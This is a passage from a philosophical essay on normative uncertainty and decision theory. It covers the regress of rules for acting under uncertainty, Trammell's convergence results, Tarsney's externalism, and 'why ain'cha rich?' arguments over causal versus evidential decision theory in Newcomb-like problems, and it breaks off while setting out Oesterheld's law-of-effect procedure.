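The complaint about guidance is hard to reconcile with the fact that people who are unsure about nearly everything still manage to act. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, in a 2014 essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, explains this by distinguishing conscious uncertainty from dispositional uncertainty, which is the attitude he has towards any claim he wouldn't bet his life on. He can simply play a chord on a guitar because he is only dispositionally uncertain about its strings, but on a banjo he is consciously unsure and has to try to play one. People need rules only for the doubts they are conscious of, and at some level they have no more conscious doubts.

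This does not make the resulting choice safer. Sepielli imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a child may take a certain medicine, takes a huge swig of coffee, feels a rush of confidence and writes the prescription. The parents have no more reason to be reassured than if she had written it while still in doubt.

He still thinks it better to consider some rules before making an unguided choice, which he calls a leap. If the agent facing the $100,000 has noticed both rules but simply follows My Favourite Theory, it gives no weight to a rule that it thinks may be right. If it combines them by some third rule, even one it has not examined, it at least takes both into account. A leap need not be random. Sepielli's doctor remains certain that she should not give the child turpentine, and an agent with no idea how to mix CDT and EDT can still rule out any act that both theories rank below the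 same alternative.

Sepielli also thinks the rules are worth examining, because he sees moral reasoning as a kind of evidence-gathering. He cites a 1967 paper in which I. J. Good showed that, from the agent's own point of view, more evidence is almost always worth having. But Good's proof assumes that gathering evidence uses no resources, and reflection takes time.

### When to stop deliberating

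In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin asks what makes it rational to stop deliberating. His regress includes practical questions, such as whether one has thought of enough alternatives, as well as the question of which decision rule to apply. According to a summary by Philip Trammell, an economist who has worked on a related regress, Lin concludes that deliberation must end after finitely many steps, and that ending it is justified once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts.

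This seems right for many cases. An agent with 80% credence in EDT and only $1,000 in the clear box would take one box under either My Favourite Theory or expected choiceworthiness, so it has little to gain from working out which rule to use. With $100,000 in the clear box and 80% credence in CDT, the rules conflict and much more money is at stake, so more thought may be worthwhile. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* points out that each further level takes much more effort to think through, while the benefits soon diminish.

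But an agent also needs some way of judging whether more thought would be worthwhile, and it could deliberate about that too. *Two paradoxes* raises a similar objection to the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal that agents decide at some level to stop deliberating and act. A solution to the regress has to show, rather than assume, that stopping there is rational. Lin's condition is easier to defend because it lets the agent stop unless going on is obviously better, which does not require a precise estimate.

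Even so, an agent can rationally stop deliberating and still choose irrationally. *Two paradoxes* argues for judging each level separately, using a puzzle as an example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. It may be rational for them to trust quick reasoning in general, since checking everything would take too long, but they have still reasoned badly about the ball. Similarly, an agent could be right to stop thinking about rules for mixing CDT and EDT and still take the wrong number of boxes.

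### Scores that converge

Trammell, in work published in 2021, tries to show that an agent can doubt the rules at every level and still have a definite score for each act. Each decision theory gives the act a score. Each mixing rule turns those scores into a single score, and if the rules disagree, the agent applies them again to their own results. Trammell proves that the scores converge on one number if the following conditions hold:

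- The agent has credence in only finitely many rules, and each of them gives an answer for every possible set of scores and credences.
- All the scores are on the same numerical scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful.
- Each rule compromises: when the scores differ, its result is strictly between the lowest and the highest.
- Each rule is continuous, so slightly different scores produce only a slightly different result.
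- The agent has the same credences in the same rules at every level.

He can drop the last two conditions if the levels continue beyond every finite number.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory on which an act scores 0, and credence 0.6 in a theory on which it scores 100. Rule A gives the two scores weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which exaggerates the more credible theory's lead. Rule B gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which favours the less credible theory. The act's overall score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70 under Rule A and 40 under Rule B.

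Suppose the agent also has credence 0.4 in Rule A and 0.6 in Rule B. It can then apply each rule's weights to 70 and 40. Rule A gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49, and Rule B gives 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58.

| Times applied | Rule A | Rule B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 3 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 53.41 | 54.22 | 0.81 |

The gap between the two scores shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size each time, and both scores converge on about 53.8. The example meets Trammell's conditions. It has only two rules, and each takes a weighted average, which exists for any pair of scores and changes smoothly with them. All the weights are above zero, so the average is always strictly between the two scores. The scale and the agent's credences stay the same throughout.

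If Rule A instead always takes the lowest score and Rule B always takes the highest, they give 0 and 100 every time. Trammell calls rules that don't compromise between scores "stubborn".

A rule in which the agent has little credence can also end up deciding its choice. In Trammell's example, one act is 99% likely to be worth 1 and otherwise worth 0, while a second is certain to be worth 0.0001. The agent has 99% credence in expected choiceworthiness and 1% in a rule that judges acts by their worst case. Expected choiceworthiness gives the first act 0.99, and the worst-case rule gives it 0. Weighting these scores by credence gives 0.9801, and the score falls by another 1% at each further level because the worst-case rule always gives 0. By the 917th level it is below 0.0001, so the agent prefers the second act.

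Changing the scale between levels can also prevent the process from settling. MacAskill's thesis describes an agent unsure whether to average scores or their square roots. If the agent rescales the results after each level, the two acts it is comparing swap scores every time. Trammell replies that the scale must stay fixed. He also calls the square-root rule incoherent as stated, because how its scores compare with those of expected choiceworthiness depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

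Trammell sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT to discuss expected utility theory and its risk-averse rivals, but his procedure can still be tried on MacAskill's Sophie. One-boxing scores 2 million lives. Two-boxing scores 1.98 million if she mixes the theories by her present credences, and 2.2 million if she uses the credences she would have after two-boxing, which is the evidential way. Suppose she is as unsure about these ways of mixing as she is about the theories, with 51% credence in the evidential way, falling to 40% if she two-boxes. Mixing the two scores by her present credences gives 0.51 × 2.2 + 0.49 × 1.98 = 2.09 million, and using her later credences gives 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.98 = 2.07 million. Both figures are above 2 million, so averaging them at higher levels cannot change the recommendation. Under this procedure, Sophie should take both boxes, which is the choice MacAskill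 used the case to argue against.

In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Tarsney calls Trammell's results important but doubts that they solve the problem in general. The results require rules that compromise, which My Favourite Theory does not do, and many moral theories rank acts without scoring them or leave some acts unranked. Tarsney also thinks that an ideal reasoner should have some credence in infinitely many rules, whose scores may have no upper or lower limit. Trammell grants that people may rarely be certain of his assumptions, including the requirement to compromise.

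### A norm that applies whatever the agent believes

Tarsney's own solution is that at least one norm applies even to agents who doubt or reject it, a view he calls externalism. If norms applied only to agents who believed in them, he argues, an agent with any credence in a rival norm that forbids an act would need a higher norm to permit acting despite the doubt. A reasonable agent will have at least a little doubt at every level, so it could never rationally do anything, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

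Tarsney states the argument for agents who can reason instantly and without effort, so they can't justify stopping by a lack of time. He finds Sepielli's conclusion that every agent must eventually leap plausible for people, but much less so for these agents.

He also argues, without relying on the regress, that any general account of rationality will apply to people who disagree with it. Otherwise a person's opinion about what is rational would be true just because they held it, and it would be hard to say what the opinion was about.

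The simplest version of externalism is that the correct theory of how to act applies to everyone, however little they believe it. A defender of CDT could say this about CDT and ignore mixing. Tarsney rejects this version because of a case by the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. An agent is evenly split between two theories and can accept or refuse a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One theory assigns a value of 1 to the first outcome and −2 to the second, and the other theory reverses these values. The gamble's expected value is −0.5 under either theory, so each theory alone implies that the agent should refuse it. But suppose the agent also knows that the outcome will be the one to which the correct theory assigns 1. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1, yet an agent who followed the correct theory alone would refuse it.

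Tarsney instead gives the special status to the enkratic principle, which requires agents to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In the version he uses, they do this by maximising expected choiceworthiness. The agent's doubts about what is valuable affect its choice, but its doubts about the principle do not, so the regress stops there.

Tarsney's solution may not help an agent unsure between CDT and EDT. His principle takes account of beliefs about reasons but ignores beliefs about what rationality requires, and CDT and EDT are usually understood as theories of what rationality requires. On that reading, the agent's credence in EDT should not affect its choice. The word "expected" in the principle also needs interpreting, since CDT and EDT calculate expectations differently. One could still use Tarsney's solution to mix the two theories by treating them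 as disagreeing about reasons, with CDT counting only what an act causes and EDT also counting what it indicates. One could instead give MacAskill's mixing rule the special status, but that would need a separate argument.

### Convergence at one moment and learning over time

The scores in the table approach 53.8 without the agent learning anything. All the levels apply to a single moment, and the calculation only works out what the agent's existing doubts imply. The scores would approach 53.8 even if the theory that scores the act at 0 were correct.

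To learn, an agent would have to do one of these calculations before each choice and revise its credences in the theories between choices. Neither Trammell's proof nor MacAskill's formula includes a method for revising those credences, and Trammell's proof does not show that they would converge on the correct theory.

A learner must therefore get such a method from somewhere else and hold it fixed while it learns. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Adam Elga's remark that certain norms for forming beliefs "must be dogmatic with respect to their own correctness". The learner also needs a stable scale, so that a dollar or a life counts the same from one day to the next, and a fixed way to turn credences into a choice. That could be one rule that it follows despite its doubts, as Tarsney proposes, or a set of compromising rules that meets Trammell's conditions.

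The agent could also use experience to update its confidence in My Favourite Theory or expected choiceworthiness, but it would need a standard for which results count in a rule's favour. If CDT and EDT disagree about that standard, the agent cannot choose a standard without already favouring one of the two theories.

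## Whether good results are evidence for a decision theory

An agent unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT might compare how rich each theory's followers became, much as a doctor unsure which of two drugs is better can look at which patients recovered. Critics call this circular because payoffs support a theory only if the agent already has a view about which payoffs to compare, and that view may itself favour one of the theories.

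### A hundred rounds of Newcomb's problem

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, makes the charge precise. Let "EDT" stand for the hypothesis that EDT is the correct theory of rational choice, let "CDT" stand for its rival, and let E be some evidence. Then

P(EDT | E) / P(CDT | E) = P(EDT) / P(CDT) × P(E | EDT) / P(E | CDT)

The agent multiplies the ratio of its credence in EDT to its credence in CDT by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if EDT is correct divided by its probability if CDT is correct. If the evidence was equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credences do not change.

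Suppose an agent with credence 0.4 in EDT and 0.6 in CDT watches 100 people play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Fifty take one box and fifty take both. The predictor makes one mistake, about a one-boxer, who leaves with nothing. The one-boxers average $980,000 and the two-boxers $1,000.

A predictor this accurate makes exactly one mistake in 100 rounds about 37% of the time. That probability depends on the predictor's accuracy, not on whether one-boxing is rational. A believer in CDT and a believer in EDT would both have calculated the same figure, and both would have expected the one-boxers to leave richer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the agent's credence in EDT is still 0.4 and would remain there after another million rounds.

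The agent needs a bridging principle to change its credences, a premise that connects how well people do with which theory is correct. For example, it might think the correct theory's followers are 90% likely to come out ahead in a run like this one. The one-boxers' success would then be nine times as probable if EDT is correct, and the agent's credence in EDT would rise from 0.4 to about 0.86.

But an agent that understands the game cannot consistently think this. It knows the predictor is accurate, so it expects one-boxers to be richer whichever theory is correct. An agent that did not yet know how accurate the predictor was could avoid the contradiction, but only by believing that predictors are probably inaccurate if CDT is correct. It is hard to see why the correct theory of rational choice should affect how accurate predictors are.

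The principle makes more sense as a claim about reasons. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version by the philosopher Christopher Meacham: if we expect the users of one theory to be generally richer than the users of another, that is some reason to favour the first theory. An agent that accepts Meacham's principle can count Newcomb's problem in favour of EDT as soon as it hears the rules, because the rules are enough to form the expectation. Watching all 100 rounds will not change the mind of an agent that rejects the principle.

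An agent that follows the law of effect repeats whatever has worked. It doesn't need to believe that good results are evidence for a decision theory, because its learning rule already treats a high payoff as the sign of a good choice. An agent that revises its credences has to defend that belief, and the best-known defense is the old taunt "Why ain'cha rich?"

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out a careful version of this argument, taken from *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011). One-boxing has the higher average return in Newcomb's problem, and everyone can see this. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

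The word "foreseeably" matters because results can also come from luck. A person who buys a winning lottery ticket gets rich without having chosen wisely. But two-boxers cannot blame their results on bad luck, because they knew in advance that they would probably leave with $1,000.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." When a two-boxer chooses, the opaque box is almost certainly empty, so he can get $1,000 or nothing, and he takes the $1,000. The typical one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 and settled for $1,000,000. James Joyce replied in the same way in 1999. According to *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021), Joyce argues that followers of EDT do better because they have better options, but that they choose badly among them.

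Joyce also retold the story in a way that makes two-boxing more appealing. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and holds out a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he deposited a million dollars in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Refusing the bill now will not change your balance.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells compares one-boxers to people who are rewarded for their eye colour. In his example, an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Each month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box and makes $1 million, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer only because of his eyes, and he gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells then supposes that the predictor in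 Newcomb's problem scans people's brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. In his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

A defender of EDT can accept what Wells says about the eye-colour case and still reject the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Blue knows his eye colour, so his choice gives him no new evidence about what is in the box, and under EDT he too should take both. The player in Newcomb's problem does not know what the scan showed, and her choice is excellent evidence about it. CDT and EDT disagree about whether that difference matters.

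Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has also attacked the appeal to opportunities. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) discusses stories, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone acts on her own initiative but a hidden controller would have stopped her from doing anything else. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also excuse the two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to get rich.

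Lewis did not think he had refuted the one-boxers, and he called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to show that a predictor can reward irrational people under any theory of rationality, so he tried to imagine one who leaves a million for whichever choice is irrational under EDT. But such a predictor is impossible if the player knows his policy and trusts his accuracy. Under EDT, one-boxing is better whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Once the player learns that a choice brings a million, making that choice is the best news available, and so it is rational under EDT. Unlike followers of CDT, followers of EDT can never knowingly pass up the well-rewarded choice.

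In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz traces the disagreement to the question of when two people face the same choice. He imagines hosting a dinner at which supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but nobody would count this in favour of CDT, because results are evidence about how well people decide only if those people faced the same choice.

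Ahmed groups players by the information they have when they choose. By that standard, all 100 players above faced the same choice, and the one-boxers did better. Schwarz groups players by the facts outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box. By his standard, the only usable comparison in the 100 rounds is among the 51 players whose opaque box was empty. Fifty of them took both boxes and got $1,000, and one took only the empty box and got nothing. Supporters of FDT use a broader grouping than either. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, they count a player who sees a million dollars and a player who sees an empty box as facing the same problem, and under this grouping FDT's followers do better.

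Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his own grouping without begging the question, and argues that his opponents cannot justify theirs either. He says Ahmed's argument for EDT "has EDT as a premise". Anyone who scores a learner's past choices faces the same difficulty. This makes the charge of circularity serious, because an agent has to group the cases before it can compile the statistics it hopes to learn from.

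### When followers of EDT end up poorer

One-boxers could try to defend their principle by applying it consistently and accepting the consequences. Arntzenius argues in *No Regrets* (2008) that they would not like those consequences.

In Arntzenius's example, Mary follows EDT and must bet on every game between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If the predictor says she will win, she expects to win $2 by betting on the Red Sox or $1 by betting on the Yankees. If the predictor says she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius says a CDT agent would ignore the predictions, since they do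 not affect who wins the game, and bet on the Yankees for an average gain of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price objected to this example, and Wells, who wants to reach the same conclusion as Arntzenius, agrees that it fails. Before the announcement, Mary also expects a bet on the Yankees to do better, and EDT does not yet advise her against it. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better than those who bet on the Yankees. The example also raises a problem for the CDT agent, because if she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet.

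Wells's replacement gives everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gets her nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he sets the light by tossing another coin. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

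Suppose that the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor expected her to, and he would have turned the light off if the box held the invoice. The box must therefore hold the cheque, and she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of the cheque is only 2/3, so taking it is worth about $2,667. She therefore pays. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000, so she pays in that case too.

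She can foresee that if she looks, she will waste $3,000 and lose an average of $2,000 overall. Her best option is to pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, which loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains an average of $1,000.

According to Weatherson, Ahmed answers that the two agents are not in equivalent situations even at the first step, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent expects a full box and a CDT agent expects an empty one. If a difference in expectations makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can no longer use their original argument.

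Weatherson also offers a game in which the players have the same beliefs when their choices diverge. The player sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. It has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say for each side of the coin. If her answer surprises it or gives it no information, it guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

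| Coin | She says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every sensible theory recommends "Up". On tails, an EDT agent reasons that if she says "Down", the demon almost certainly predicted it and will correctly guess tails, giving her 44. If she says "Up", the demon almost certainly predicted "Up" for both sides, so it will guess at random and she can expect 34. She says "Down", so her answers reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over many games. Dmitri Gallow has proposed a version of CDT that gives weight to both of the demon's possible predictions. Its followers say "Up" on tails as well, so the demon has to guess, and they average 127.

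If the 400 were 50 instead, followers of Gallow's theory would average 39.5 and followers of EDT would still average 42, so the ranking would reverse. But that number matters only when the coin lands heads, and then both theories recommend "Up" whether it is 400 or 50. A measure of success that depends on this number therefore doesn't test the reasoning the two theories disagree about.

Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT cannot coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, although supporters of a theory such as FDT perhaps can. An updateless agent ranks whole policies before the coin lands, so in the example it would say "Up" on tails when the prize is 400 and "Down" when it is 50. It always adopts the policy with the higher long-run average, so judging theories by that average is close to assuming that an updateless theory is right.

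Supporters of CDT can design a measure that suits them too. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. They discuss a choice between two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. Taking X yields an average of $10 and taking Y yields $20, so Erica takes Y.

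Chloe ends up defending X. Someone who keeps taking X gives up $10 a round, since she could have had the $20. Someone who keeps taking Y gives up $70 a round, because X would have paid an average of $90 in those rounds. Chloe decides that rational people create the most wealth with their choices, whether or not they end up holding the most. This connects rationality with success, but she arrived at her measure by rejecting every version that conflicted with her judgements about particular games, so she could hardly use it to persuade Erica.

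### Greene's experiments

Greene thinks that decision theorists should welcome tests of this kind and be clearer about how they run them. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who tries to find out what works but does not decide what counts as a cure. Decision theorists likewise try to find out what works, without deciding what people should want.

He takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose that you and a stranger must each name heads or tails, and you both win a prize if your answers match. In traditional game theory, the two answers are equally good, so you should pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say heads. If 90% do, two strangers match 82% of the time. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification. Someone who reasoned only from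 axioms, without looking at results, would have missed the rule of saying heads.

Greene's main argument is that rationality should not be a handicap. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, but when everything else is equal, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. He also rejects the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, and whether taking one box is irrational is the point in dispute.

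An experiment needs an independent variable, which is the thing that the experimenter changes in order to see what difference it makes. Greene describes three experiments on Newcomb's problem:

| What the experimenter varies | What happens to the prediction | Best in the ordinary version | Best in the transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | The experimenter holds it fixed | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
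| The act | It varies with the act | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The whole decision theory | It varies with the theory | One-boxing | One-boxing |

If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than they would have got by one-boxing. Supporters of CDT would choose this experiment. If she lets the prediction vary with the act, one-boxers do better in the ordinary version but not in the transparent version, because there she compares people who can see the same contents. Supporters of EDT can appeal to this second experiment, though it measures a correlation, not an effect. If she instead gives people whole decision theories before the predictor examines them, a theory that recommends one-boxing causes its users to find the million in both versions.

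Greene prefers to vary whole theories. He argues that one-boxers and two-boxers can then agree that causes matter, and disagree only about whether to measure the effects of acts or of theories.

One obstacle is that decision theory is about what an agent should do given its beliefs, which might be false. In Nozick's original story, the player merely has enormous confidence in the predictor, so we can't infer how much money anyone would really win. Greene deals with this in three steps. The theorist first describes all the agent's beliefs that bear on the decision, then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that whatever the agent considers 99% likely happens 99% of the time. Finally, the theorist works out the average results of each act or theory in that situation. Greene calls the imagined situation an "idealized experimental resolution" and points out that philosophers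 already rely on one whenever they say that one-boxers tend to be richer.

He adds two conditions for a fair test of an ideal theory. The agents must have unlimited reasoning power, and the rewards must not depend on the name of the theory they use. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, we learn nothing about CDT, just as we learn nothing about a flu drug if someone poisons the patients who receive it. Newcomb's problem meets the second condition because its rewards depend on a predicted act that agents with various theories might perform.

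The smoking lesion shows that Greene's test does not always favour EDT. The agent, Susan, believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so in the imagined trial an independent process gives the lesion to some share of the population. Suppose that half of each group gets cancer, which takes away 10 units of utility, and that smoking adds 1. People who received a theory that recommends smoking then average −4, while those who received one that forbids it average −5. Greene's test therefore favours smoking and taking one box, the combination FDT recommends.

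Greene does not claim that anyone has yet produced a fully satisfactory theory of this type. Edward McClennen's proposal, for instance, has agents keep their earlier resolutions, which does not help an agent who first hears about the prediction after the predictor has made it. Greene mentions FDT as a possible way around such problems.

Greene's comparison with drug trials is strongest where people already agree about what to measure. In Schelling's game, nobody disputes that matching answers win the prize and that people should want to match more often. In Newcomb's problem, the three experiments give different answers, so an agent has to decide which of them measures rationality before it can learn anything from the results. Greene tests whole theories because he thinks rationality should not make people worse off, a bridging principle that Lewis would reject. Greene accepts that someone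 who judges rationality by the effects of acts should admit that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

Greene's experiments are thought experiments, so the theorist deduces their results from the description of the problem instead of observing them. They also assume that agents adopt a theory before the predictor studies them. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, Greene says, no theory the agent adopts can influence it, and the experiment would instead test whatever produced the agent. A learner faces a milder form of this difficulty whenever it changes theories, because a switch on Wednesday cannot affect a prediction made on Tuesday.

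Greene's approach gives real trials a larger role when agents have limited time and ability. A theory that gives excellent advice after a week of calculation may be useless to someone who has a minute. One could test several theories under a time limit, on a chosen set of problems, and compare their average results. The ranking would depend on how much weight each problem received.

### A problem that defeats any theory

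Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every fair test. Skalse argues for this in general by taking any decision theory and constructing a problem in which another theory does better.

Call the theory XDT. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out what XDT recommends in this situation. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 if XDT does not. The agent knows all of this.

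| XDT permits | Opaque box | An agent following XDT gets | A rival could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 from the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | Nothing | $1,000 from the transparent box |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 from the transparent box |

In the first two cases, some other theory beats XDT by $1,000. In the third, an agent who always takes the transparent box never does worse than a follower of XDT and may do better. Replacing XDT with an improved theory does not help, because one can build the same problem around it. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act.

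The problem avoids several of the usual complaints about Newcomb's problem. Nobody has to predict the agent, since it is enough to calculate what XDT recommends. The payoffs depend on which box the agent takes, not on the agent's theory. Joyce's reply does not apply, because followers of XDT and followers of its rival find the same things in the boxes. XDT loses even if we group cases by what is outside the agent's control, as Schwarz prefers.

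Skalse considers the reply that the agents still face different problems because they have different beliefs. He distinguishes three kinds of equivalence. Two situations are physically equivalent if the same acts lead to the same results, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. A follower of XDT and a follower of its rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows which theory she follows, they have different expectations about how they will act, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent.

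If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the comparison does not count against XDT. But then many comparisons in Newcomb's problem are unfair too. An EDT agent who knows that she follows EDT can predict that she will take one box and infer that the opaque box is probably full. A CDT agent can likewise infer that hers is probably empty. Neither side could then use the other's results against it, unless the players could not predict their own choices.

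Skalse also considers the reply that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers get less than the rival theory's followers. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box, so $1,000 is the best it can do for them. But an agent who follows the rival theory and collects $2,000 does not seem to have made a mistake. If neither agent is mistaken, rational choice depends on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

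The argument means that a learner gains nothing by waiting for a theory that never loses. Any record of results comes from a particular mixture of problems, and a different mixture could have favoured another theory. The record might still be useful to an agent that expects similar problems, but it would be a poor guide to which theory is correct in general, if any is.

### Whether there is a fact to discover

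*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that probably no decision theory is objectively correct. Its author says that arguing about the best decision theory is more like arguing about the best programming language than about the chemical structure of benzene.

The essay grants that one theory is better than another if its recommendations lead to better outcomes. This standard is clear enough in everyday life, but when someone can predict the agent, it splits into several questions with different answers, of which the essay lists eight. One is who would do better if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. The answer favours CDT, because the miracle would break the link between the choice and the prediction. Another is whether agents who more often choose what CDT recommends in fact do better than agents who more often choose what EDT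 recommends. The answer to that favours EDT. One could also ask about a miracle when someone designs the agent, or about which programmers build the most successful agents. The author thinks that once someone has specified which question she means, there is nothing left to dispute.

The author also doubts that ordinary intuitions about choice apply here. A "Floating Decision Theory" might tell people who have fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would have excellent results, but it is not a real option. The author argues that Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, since it treats both acts as open while assuming that the agent could never have surprised the predictor. This criticism is too strong for the usual version, in which the predictor is sometimes wrong. A commenter reasonably objects that a decision theory only has to say how to choose among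 the available options, not determine what they are.

Another commenter points out that before modern chemistry, people had many ways of classifying materials and might have concluded that none was best. Then chemists found one that was far more useful than the rest. The commenter adds that decision theory has also made progress, and that decision theorists might yet find concepts that make the present disagreement look confused. A third commenter replies that people are arguing about what they really ought to do, and not only about what kind of agent it would be useful to build, so most of the debate is not about usefulness.

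The essay presents the argument as a strong initial case, not a proof. The argument does establish that "better results" is ambiguous, as do Greene's three experiments. But a believer in CDT can accept this and say that rationality is about only one of the questions. Schwarz takes roughly this position. He thinks that no success-based argument can settle the matter without begging the question, but that two-boxing is still right. The lack of a neutral test does not show that there is no correct answer.

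If the anti-realist is right, an agent with 0.4 credence in EDT has a puzzling state of mind, since there is no fact for it to be 40% confident about. The agent could still ask which theory would best serve a particular purpose, such as making money in a given environment, and experience could help answer that.

### What results can teach

Supporters of every theory can agree about how accurate a predictor is, if they count carefully. Suppose 90 of 100 players take one box and the predictor is right about 90 players. He may have predicted one-boxing for everyone, in which case the ten two-boxers also found the million and left with $1,001,000 each.

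An agent should therefore record separately how often one-boxers and two-boxers find the million. Under EDT, one-boxing is better only if the rate for one-boxers exceeds the rate for two-boxers by more than 0.001. If an EDT agent concludes from the record that the two rates are equal, it will start taking both boxes, but its confidence in EDT will not change. A CDT agent will take both boxes whatever the rates are, unless it learns that its choice can affect the contents.

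Agents can also learn how often their choices match those of others. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an EDT agent stays silent because the two prisoners are 80% likely to choose alike. If the agent learns that similar pairs match only 60% of the time, it should confess, because it can expect 3.8 years in prison if it stays silent and 3 if it confesses. An EDT agent should confess in this case whenever the probability of matching is below two-thirds.

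Experience can also show how often each kind of problem comes up. This matters to anyone choosing which theory to follow from now on, like the people Nozick imagined choosing between a CDT pill and an EDT pill. Followers of EDT average $979,000 more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and $2,000 less in Wells's game with the coin and the light. The EDT pill will therefore earn more on average if more than about one in 490 of these problems is a Newcomb's problem, assuming that the theories will differ on no other problems and that the predictors have not yet made their predictions.

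A person could estimate that proportion by counting. After looking at her count, a committed believer in CDT could take the EDT pill because of its effects on later predictions, and still think that two-boxing is the rational choice until the pill began to work.

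## The view that repeating what has paid leads to evidential decision theory

An agent can also let results guide its choices without forming any opinion about decision theories. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits will sit more often, without having any credence in CDT or EDT. Psychologists call this pattern the law of effect. In a review of its history, the psychologist Leo Postman credits Edward Thorndike with the phrase but traces the principle back much further.

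Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, applies the law of effect to Newcomb-like problems. An agent following this law looks back at similar problems and chooses the act that high rewards followed. It can do this without observing what the other act would have yielded, although the lack of such observations might seem to make decision theories untestable. Oesterheld shows that such an agent ends up following evidential decision theory.

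### The procedure and the proof

A simple version of the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort past problems into groups, so that the problems in a group looked alike to the agent when it had to choose.
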